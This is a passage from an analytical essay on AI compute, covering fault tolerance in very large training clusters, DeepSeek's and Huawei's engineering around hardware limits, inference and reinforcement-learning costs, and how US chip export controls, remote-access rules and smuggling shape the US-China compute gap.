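where M is the number of small portions into which each copy divides its text, and V is the number of separate stretches of layers that each chip handles. With 16 stages, 64 portions and V = 1, chips idle for 23% as long as they work. Now suppose the developer doubles its chips by running twice as many copies. If the batch stays the same size, each copy gets 32 portions and the figure rises to 47%. The developer could enlarge the batch, but beyond some point a larger batch teaches the model less per token. Careful scheduling kept the real loss much smaller for Llama 3, whose utilisation fell from 43% on about 8,000 chips to 41% on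 16,000.

Every copy also has to wait for the slowest chip, so a single chip that still works but has become slow can hold up thousands of others. Such a chip is hard to find because the symptom looks like a slow network. Llama 3's training speed also varied by 1–2% with the time of day because midday heat slowed the chips.

Failures are worse. When a chip breaks, the others can't finish the step, so engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to resume, and after a failure all the chips reload the latest one. If chips fail independently and at a steady rate, doubling their number halves the time between failures. Recovery also gets slower. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, found that opening the connections among Meta's chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The share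 of time left for training is

1 − (recovery time / time between failures)

At 100,000 chips they expected a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44%.

These numbers imply a limit on how large such a cluster should be. If recovery always takes 10 minutes and failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, then

useful output = chips × (1 − chips / 180,000)

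which peaks at 90,000 chips. Beyond that, each extra chip costs the cluster more in failures than it adds in work, and at 180,000 the cluster does nothing but recover. A developer would of course stop long before that and run two separate jobs instead. But it means that, for a single training run, more chips can't make up for poor fault recovery.

The estimate of a failure every 18 minutes may be pessimistic. A recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, or one every 2.6 hours at eight chips per server. At the same rate per server, a 98,000-chip cluster would be interrupted every 51 minutes and spend 80% of its time training, and adding chips would increase output up to about 250,000 chips. A new cluster spread over several buildings may well fail more often than an established one, but the 44% figure depends heavily on how much more often.

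### Keeping the rest of the cluster running

Salpekar and colleagues avoided restarting the whole cluster after each failure. They divided 98,000 H100s in four buildings into 12 groups of 8,192, each training a copy of the same model. When a chip fails, only its copy drops out, and the other 11 keep training. The missing copy later fetches the current weights from one of them. It contributes a correction of zero for the step it spent catching up, which brings all 12 back into agreement.

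In a test, the engineers shut down one copy on purpose. The whole cluster stopped for about three minutes in total, instead of ten. Over an 18-minute cycle, that means 8 minutes at full speed, 7 minutes at eleven-twelfths of full speed and 3 minutes stopped, which averages to 80% of full output.

Going from 44% to 80% is a compute multiplier of 1.8. On a small cluster, the same technique would achieve almost nothing. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a Meta job on 1,024 chips. Even if each recovery took 10 minutes, the job would lose only 2% of its time, so eliminating failures would be a multiplier of about 1.02. This multiplier therefore grows with the cluster, as the transformer's did, unlike the multiplier of 1.5 in the opening example. The difference from the transformer is that the gain appears at a scale that only a few companies have reached.

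### What developers have achieved

Early large training runs were interrupted often. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that training of OPT-175B, an older Meta model, was interrupted over 40 times in two weeks on fewer than 1,000 chips. Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16 times as many chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that MegaScale, a system built by TikTok's Chinese parent company ByteDance, recovered from more than 100 failures during a run of several weeks. The table compares these results with those of ByteDance's later system, ByteRobust, and Meta's more recent work.

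| Training job | Chips | Time between interruptions | Time spent training | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (Meta) | 992 | about 8 hours | – | – |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 12,288 | – | – | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | over 90% | 38–43% |
| ByteRobust (ByteDance) | 9,600 | – | up to 97% | – |
| Recurring job (Meta) | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% | – |
| Test of separate recovery (Meta) | about 98,000 | 18 minutes (estimate) | 44% before, 80% after | about 45% |

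Utilisation normally covers only the time when training is running, so multiplying the last two columns gives the share of the chips' peak speed achieved over the whole period, including interruptions. That share was roughly 37% for Llama 3. For the 98,000-chip cluster, it would be 20% with the old recovery method and 36% with the new one.

Meta has become much better at avoiding interruptions. OPT-175B had about one every 8,000 chip-hours and the recurring job had one every 83,000, a tenfold improvement. Newer hardware explains some of this, since *TrainMover* cites evidence that H100s run twice as long between failures as the A100s that OPT used. That would leave about a fivefold improvement for everything else, including automatic diagnosis and the removal of servers that keep having problems.

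ByteDance, a Chinese company, already had the skill to run 10,000 chips well, which matters for the question of restricting know-how. MegaScale reported 55.2% utilisation, against 38–43% for Llama 3. Utilisation on different models and chips isn't strictly comparable, but these figures give no sign that American developers were ahead at this scale. There is no comparable public record for a Chinese cluster of 100,000 chips.

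### DeepSeek's slower links

DeepSeek's V3 shows how engineering can make up for worse hardware. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia adapted from the H100 to comply with American export rules. The H800 kept the H100's speed at the kinds of arithmetic that AI training uses, but its links to other chips in the same server carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

Slow links were a serious problem for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts that sends each token to 8 of 256 specialised blocks in a layer. DeepSeek spread those blocks over 64 chips in eight servers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), moving the tokens between chips took about as long as the calculation itself. If the chips had alternated between the two tasks, they would have sat idle about half the time.

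DeepSeek's engineers gave up tensor parallelism in training because it relies most on the links that Nvidia had slowed, and they saved enough memory to manage without it. They wrote a new pipeline schedule, DualPipe, in which each chip processes one portion of text while data for another is in transit. They also changed the model to suit the network by limiting each token to blocks on at most four servers. Each token therefore crosses the slow network between servers at most four times, then travels over the faster links inside each server.

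This required up to 20 of each chip's processing units to handle communication instead of calculation, about 15% of the total if the H800 has as many units as the H100. Even so, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's review of the hardware, puts utilisation at 43.7%, slightly above the best figure for Llama 3. The comparison somewhat favours DeepSeek, because V3 did most of its arithmetic in a less precise format that can run twice as fast, while the 43.7% is measured against the peak speed of the ordinary format.

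So know-how made up for lower-quality links but not for having fewer chips. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but the company says that policy and regulatory constraints limited the network to just over 2,000. With the same methods and utilisation, 16,384 chips would have done eight times as much work.

A developer with unrestricted chips can use these methods too. According to the technical report, DualPipe wastes less time than older schedules even when communication is light. DeepSeek may have invented DualPipe because of the H800's slow links, but it also makes an H100 more productive.

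### Huawei's chips as a test

Huawei's Ascend chips are a test of the opposite case, in which hardware has to be useful before the know-how to use it has matured. Nvidia's customers can use software developed over years around its CUDA programming system. Huawei has an equivalent, CANN, but much of the software written for Nvidia's chips has to be rewritten to run on it.

Weak engineering of the whole machine doesn't seem to be holding Huawei back. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, judged its large linked system to be ahead of Nvidia's on some measures because of its networking, optics and software, though Nvidia's did 2.6 times as much calculation per watt.

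*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but still struggled with training. In June 2026, a team that included Huawei announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The team adjusted every weight in the model, which requires far more communication between chips than running it.

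That is real progress but modest evidence about frontier training. The news came from a social media post by the Shenzhen government, and it is hard to tell how well the cluster ran without figures for utilisation or interruptions. Post-training usually takes much less compute than pretraining. If Ascend chips fail about as often as Nvidia's, a cluster of 1,000 would lose little time to failures even with inefficient recovery.

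The software has developed quickly since then. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six programming tools and libraries, including the one that moves tokens among experts. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan and Patel (2026) describe a trade between DeepSeek, which can't buy the compute it needs, and Huawei, which has no frontier laboratory to prove that its chips can train and run leading models. They already call Huawei's ecosystem "mature and well developed", and they expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027.

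If they are right, Ascend no longer counts as hardware without know-how. But most of the evidence for that maturity concerns inference. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve customers on Ascend 950 chips, and TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system was already carrying substantial traffic. AI Proem's *Part 2*, a commentary on V4's release, argues that running V4 on Ascend doesn't prove that Huawei can replace Nvidia for frontier training or that CANN has caught up with CUDA.

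DeepSeek's next model should be a better test. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 as the core training hardware for that model. *Huawei Ascend 950DT* (Gerke) reports plans for a cluster that would draw about a gigawatt. DeepSeek is also helping to shape the design of future Huawei chips, according to two people cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*.

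Software and supply are hard to separate in this record. Huawei had V4 working on its newest chips within hours of the model's release, but *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* reports that DeepSeek expected limited throughput until Huawei shipped its large linked systems in quantity. In that case the know-how was ready first, and the chips were the bottleneck. DeepSeek's engineers had learned much of what they knew on Nvidia hardware, and every improvement they now make for Ascend raises the value of the chips Huawei can produce.

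### What published code leaves out

Companies have published a surprising amount of this know-how. Meta has released the code of NCCLX, its communication library for clusters of more than 100,000 chips. Si and colleagues report that NCCLX shortened each training step of Llama 4 by up to 12% and made start-up as much as 11 times faster on 96,000 chips. DeepSeek has also released its communication library, and outsiders have improved on its published methods. DeepSeek's DualPipe method fed text in from both ends of the pipeline. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that this is unnecessary and that a simpler version avoids storing a second copy of the model.

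But good public tools aren't enough to run a cluster. The Swiss project Apertus used Megatron, a widely used training framework, to scale a 70-billion-parameter model from 32 chips to 4,096. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that each chip kept about 80% of its efficiency at 4,096 chips, but only after the team had changed the model's set-up, the communication software and the network settings together. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token implies that each chip did about 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, compared with 4.5 × 10^14 in Meta's test on 24 times as many chips. The models and machines differ, so the gap only roughly indicates how much skill remains outside the public code.

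Some of this know-how develops only during a large run. ByteDance's engineers started two long runs on 9,600 chips with a basic version of their code and kept replacing it with better versions. By the end, utilisation was 1.25 times its starting value for an ordinary model and 1.58 times for a mixture-of-experts model. On that cluster, the larger gain is equivalent to adding about 5,600 chips. Wan and colleagues write that settings chosen in small tests are often not the best at large scale, which makes the best settings hard to copy from a paper or from someone else's cluster.

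Diagnosis takes even more practice. A faulty chip sometimes produces wrong numbers without reporting an error, and one wrong number can spread to every copy of the model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Google estimated this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions from such faults to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to enormous values, and the team had to find the machine that held them. Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic tool finds only 70% of these faults, so ByteDance built tests to look for the rest.

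People can take this experience to a new employer. Two of the engineers behind Meta's 98,000-chip test were listed under other companies by the time the paper appeared. But people can gain this experience in only a few places. Even Meta could run the full-scale test only once. The test exposed two unexpected delays of 45 seconds each, one from a system that smooths out power use and one from a bug. The engineers were waiting for 100,000 chips to become free again to confirm that their fixes worked.

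Simulation can replace some of that practice. Meta built a program that imitates a 100,000-chip training run on ordinary processors. It showed that the copies of the model would take 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready, and the delay on the cluster was also 0.7 seconds. A developer with no AI chips could rehearse this part of the work. But the simulator skips most of the calculation, so engineers can't use it to practice finding an overheating chip or a corrupted weight.

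## Why do serving users and reinforcement learning still take many chips?

Serving users and reinforcement learning still take many chips because both require a model to generate text one token at a time. Better methods have made each token much cheaper, but users and developers have responded by having models read and write far more.

### How a model writes

A model has to process a question before answering it. All the words are already there, so the chip can handle them together, which keeps its calculating units busy. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text and running the network again to predict the next. For every token, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory, which usually takes much longer than the arithmetic.

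Huawei's Ascend 950DT is a convenient example. *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese investment research outlet Dolphin Research, gives the planned chip 144 GB of memory, a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB a second and a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Suppose it runs a model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each. Fetching them takes

100 GB / 4,000 GB per second = 25 milliseconds

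whereas the arithmetic, at 2 FLOP per parameter, takes 0.2 milliseconds. A chip that serves one person therefore writes 40 tokens a second and spends over 99% of its time waiting for memory.

The main remedy is batching, or using each fetch of the weights for many conversations. If the chip writes the next token for 125 people at once, the fetch still takes 25 milliseconds and the arithmetic now takes just as long, so in the ideal case the chip writes 5,000 tokens a second. A larger batch would slow everyone's reply without raising that total. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) works out this trade-off between speed and cost per token for real models, accounting for the limits of the network between chips.

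Each conversation also needs its own memory. A transformer relates every new token to the earlier ones, and to avoid repeating work the chip stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token: keys, which help find the relevant tokens, and values, which hold what those tokens contribute. As *FengHuang* (2025) explains, this key-value cache grows with both the length of the text and the number of conversations in the batch. In ordinary attention, the chip has to read the whole cache for every new token.

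TechNode reports that requests in a two-hour sample of DeepSeek's traffic averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The example chip has 44 GB left after holding the weights. The table shows how many conversations of that length would fit in that memory, based on cache sizes from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model whose cache design the chip uses | Cache per token | Cache for 98,000 tokens | Conversations in 44 GB |
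|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 51 GB | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 327 KB | 32 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 6.9 GB | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.09 GB | about 500 |

The last row leaves out a small extra cache for the most recent words, which doesn't grow with the text. With the Llama design, the chip couldn't fit even one such conversation, so batching would require more chips.

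### How the main savings work

The drop from 516 KB to 70 KB comes largely from multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek developed. Ordinary attention has many "heads", which capture different kinds of relations between words, and each may store its own keys and values. MLA compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list of numbers, and the network learns how to do this during training. DeepSeek's later models also merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, look up only the relevant entries and share the cache among layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with a text of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2.

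Mixture of experts reduces the number of parameters that each token uses. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion, about 3%, for each token. The chips still have to hold all 1.6 trillion, and the conversations in a batch use different experts. The method therefore works best when many linked chips serve many people at once. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, point out that the costs of routing tokens and balancing the load make mixture of experts less efficient for small services.

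Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory a model takes up and the time needed to fetch it, and going to 4 halves them again. This loses some precision, though DeepSeek found that a 4-bit cache made V4.1-Flash only marginally worse. Quantisation doesn't always speed up arithmetic. On existing chips, multiplying V4's 4-bit expert weights by 8-bit numbers has the same peak speed as multiplying two 8-bit numbers.

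Speculative decoding also reduces how often the chip reads the large model's weights from memory. A small model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so the chip fetches the weights once for all of them. This doesn't save arithmetic, and wrong guesses waste some. It helps most when the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory and least when a large batch already keeps it busy, so the gains from batching and speculative decoding don't simply multiply.

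For agents, the largest saving may come from keeping the cache between steps. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to its text. If the model reread all of the text at every step, it would read 5.05 million tokens. With a saved cache, it would read only 100,000, about a fiftieth as many. Most of the input in DeepSeek's traffic sample came from such caches. V4.1-Flash also puts most new input through only half of its layers, using 8 billion parameters to read a token and 16 billion to write one.

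### A fleet for 500 million users

To see what all this means for the number of chips, imagine a service with 500 million daily users, each using 20,000 tokens a day, and a model with 100 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the service needs

5 × 10^8 × 20,000 × 2 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day

or about 2.3 × 10^19 a second. If each chip does 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that takes about 77,000 chips. A tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the number to 7,700. If people then start using agents that get through ten times as many tokens, it goes back up to 77,000.

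This is the average load, but a service needs enough chips for its busiest hour. If demand then is twice the average, it needs 154,000 chips, though it can use the spare ones for other work at night. The assumed speed is also optimistic for generating text. If waiting for memory limits each chip to 10^14 useful operations a second, even the average load requires 231,000 chips. The example leaves out the arithmetic of attention over long texts, spare chips to cover failures, and images and video. On the other hand, it counts the full computation for every token, although reading tokens from a saved cache takes very little.

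The tenfold rise is plausible. A single request in DeepSeek's sample had nearly five times as many input tokens as each user is allotted per day in the example. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon be running if they use cheap models.

### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall at a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after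 two years.

A 13-fold fall in price doesn't mean the work takes a thirteenth of the chips, because price also depends on profit margins. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Nils Lehr, commenting on their article, added that investors may be covering part of the cost, since AI companies have been running at a loss.

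Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of better methods. They found that the price of a fixed score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Anyone can host models with public weights, which leaves little room for a markup. For these models, the price of a given score on the same science exam fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware got about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4 and leaves roughly 3.2-fold a year for better methods, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 6.8.

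Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. The best models had become larger and wrote much more before answering. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 on a set of puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that, among the models offering the best value on the science exam, about half of the improvement was associated with higher spending per question. Adjusting for price made no difference among the seven models that set records, but seven is too few to show much.

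Companies have also been buying far more compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. These totals include training, so they don't show how much of the growth went to serving users. The world's capacity to run agents, a measure that includes memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw speed of its AI chips grew 2.6-fold.

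Each year, if that capacity grows 4.6-fold and better methods make it go three times as far, the world can do about 14 times as much AI work of a fixed quality. Even this may not be enough, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Some of the growth in demand is the rebound effect, and the rest would probably have happened anyway as more people took up AI. Stewart notes that near-daily use has more than doubled.

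### Learning from rollouts

In reinforcement learning, a model generates much of its own training material. The developer gives the model a batch of tasks, and it attempts each one several times. A program or another model scores these attempts, known as rollouts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. The chips that generate text then load the new weights, and the cycle repeats. Old rollouts soon become less useful because they record how an earlier version of the model behaved.

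One widely used algorithm compares each rollout with the others for the same task:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 are right. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the compute used to generate the attempts produces no training signal.

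Generating outputs usually takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and, with long outputs, over 90% of each training step. Its own tests found 49% for ordinary tasks and 58% for tasks needing longer reasoning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured 58–71% for one small model, and *SortedRL* (2026) reports up to 70% when outputs can run to 16,000 tokens.

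These figures are mostly shares of time, and generation's share of the arithmetic is much smaller. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation should be only a quarter of the arithmetic. If it takes 70% of the time, the chips do roughly a seventh as much arithmetic per second when generating as when training. This is partly because they wait for data from memory and partly because a few long rollouts hold up the rest. In one batch that *EfficientRollout* describes, half the answers were finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123.

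Better methods can therefore remove a lot of waste. Starting training before all the rollouts have finished made each step 10.7 times as fast for a 405-billion-parameter model on 1,024 H100s. Predicting which tasks will be too easy or too hard to teach the model anything reduced the number of rollouts one system needed by a factor of 3.35. Speculative decoding can make training about twice as fast. It is hard to tell how far these gains add up, because Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods, and figures were reported for both the compute saved per rollout and the improvement in what the model learned from it for only 12 of them.

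### What more rollouts buy

Developers now have rough scaling laws for this stage as well. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 chip-hours on experiments and found that a model's score on new problems of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve:

gain = maximum gain / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, M is the amount that gives half the maximum gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, using three times M gives 90% of the maximum gain, and tripling the compute again gives 99%. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000.

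Many of the tricks the team tested changed only how fast a run approached its ceiling, but some changed the ceiling itself. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If those fitted ceilings are right, no number of extra chips could have made up for not knowing that trick. But the trick mattered much less once the team had combined it with their other improvements.

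Other ways to raise the ceiling take more chips. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but led to a better result, and so did larger batches. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues also found that methods that look best with little compute can fall behind when there is more, so a developer with few chips may pick the wrong methods.

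More chips can't always take the place of more time. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, divided the compute budget into

rollouts = problems per batch × attempts per problem × number of updates

and looked for the best split. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. On hard problems, many attempts are needed to find a rare success. If the model succeeds once in 200 tries, 16 attempts have an 8% chance of including a success and 512 have a 92% chance. But in some of their tests 512 worked as well as any larger number up to 2,048, and the model still needed enough updates, which have to happen one after another.

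All these experiments are small by frontier standards. DeepSeek used about 100,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. That is 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining, and would take its cluster of 2,048 chips about two days. Two tenfold increases would bring reinforcement learning to nearly four times the pretraining compute, and OpenAI increased its own more than tenfold between o1 and o3. It isn't clear that the curves hold that far. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that when scores are well below the ceiling, each doubling of compute raises them by about the same amount. In mathematics, its forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but they were less reliable in coding and planning.

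### Why longer tasks cost more

Mixture of experts and quantisation reduce the compute needed for each token, but a task that takes ten times as many tokens still needs at least ten times as much compute. Compressed attention mainly prevents compute from rising even faster. In V4.1-Flash, the arithmetic for each new token rises by only a quarter when the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

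Longer tasks also give reinforcement learning less feedback for each token generated. The score often comes only at the end, so a rollout ten times as long requires generating ten times as many tokens and may still produce a single score. An agent's rollout can also include long waits while it runs a program or a test.

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that generation time grows in proportion to the length of the output, because each token depends on the one before. Scoring, by contrast, can process the finished text all at once. At 138 tokens a second, the speed in DeepSeek's traffic sample, a rollout of a million tokens takes about two hours. A developer with more chips can run more rollouts at the same time, but each will still take that long unless the chips or the decoding methods get faster.

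### Weaker and scattered chips

Neither serving users nor reinforcement learning necessarily requires one large cluster. Users' conversations are independent of each other, so a company can serve them from different cities, and rollouts are nearly as independent. Khatri and colleagues already used separate chips for generating and training. If generation takes 70% of the chip time, a developer could in principle move it elsewhere and run the updates on a cluster less than a third the size.

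Chips used for generation can also be slower at arithmetic, provided they have high memory bandwidth. Dolphin Research puts Huawei's Ascend 950DT at about 22% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B200 but half its memory bandwidth. Matching one B200 would therefore take four or five of Huawei's chips for work limited by arithmetic, but only two for work limited by memory bandwidth. RAND made a similar point about Nvidia's H20, which is 6.7 times slower than the H100 at arithmetic but has high memory bandwidth. Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China in February 2025, and Lin and Heim wanted export controls to cover it because of that bandwidth.

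Chinese companies seem to be dividing the work in this way. DeepSeek, for example, uses Ascend chips for inference. Dolphin Research reports that about 70% of the pretraining for Kimi, another leading Chinese family of models, runs on Nvidia chips rented abroad, while domestic chips are used mainly for post-training. It attributes this to industry research, so the exact share is uncertain.

Generation can also run on chips that are available only some of the time. The RLBoost system made training 1.5 to 2 times as fast by adding cheap cloud chips that the provider could take back at any moment, and another system, ROSE, borrows chips that are idle at times of day when few people use them. The new weights still have to reach all these chips after each update, which for V4-Pro would mean about 800 GB at 4 bits per weight. But in one set of tests on smaller models, fewer than 2% of the weights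 changed at each step, and sending only the changes made transfers between clusters almost 20 times as fast.

A developer can scatter the work only so far. A site needs at least six linked chips with 144 GB each just to hold V4-Pro, and many more to serve large batches efficiently. Rollouts from distant or slow chips also arrive late, and Khatri and colleagues got the best results when rollouts were at most eight updates behind. Different kinds of chip may also calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. More precise arithmetic corrected a similar mismatch in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

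Even if engineers solve all these problems, the developer still needs enough chips in total to produce all the tokens. Chip controls that reduce a rival's total supply would therefore limit how many users it can serve and how many rollouts it can generate. Inspectors who watched only the largest clusters could miss most of this work.

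## How large a compute gap do chip controls create?

The United States has about six times as much AI compute as Chinese firms can use, and strict enforcement of chip controls could raise that to 12 times in 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026). The controls account for only part of the gap, since American companies would probably outspend Chinese ones even without them. Chinese firms have also reduced the controls' effect by smuggling in restricted chips and renting others abroad.

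### What the rules cover

The first rules, in October 2022, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* dates the main revisions to October 2023 and December 2024. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia could still sell China the H800, which had slower links. The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed criterion, which ended those sales. Nvidia then sold China the H20 until the Trump administration restricted that chip too in April 2025.

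The administration later changed course and began licensing sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips deliver about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar as the H200 for training, but no more for many kinds of inference. A Chinese developer with enough H200s could therefore build a training cluster as capable as an American one for about 50% more money.

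Until November 2026, the rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had advised in 2009 that selling computing over the cloud did not count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia.

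BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of that route. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that they know will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Unless the buyer is an American company, they also need one for any shipment to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

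A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit applies to a single data center or to several linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would need about five months for a run the size of DeepSeek's R1, and more than ten years for one of 10^26 FLOP. The rule therefore blocks frontier pretraining on rented chips but still allows smaller models to be trained. It also allows rollouts and users' queries, which a developer can spread over unconnected sites.

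Other gaps remain. BIS will judge applications case by case, and it exempts systems that recommend products or videos. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Smuggled chips

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, that is enough power for over a million of them, more than the world's largest data center contained in May 2026. The smuggled chips are presumably spread across many sites, which makes them less useful for a single large training run.

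Part of the evidence is public. China records the country that made a server, while Taiwan records the country it ships the server to, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, account for some of the difference. But the servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is what AI servers cost. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips. Their total of 1.5 gigawatts also depends on private sources, which outsiders can't check.

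The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company spun off from a Chinese gaming firm, suggests that enforcement can be slow. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 on suspicion that the company was diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia added Megaspeed to its own list of barred customers the next month. The Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation. Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, though 黃 notes that officials deny any interference from above.

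Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. By then the case had become a scandal because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had briefly lost his job over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The listing also names six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that BIS will deny them licences by default, but that the rule cites a risk of diversion and no actual instance of it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

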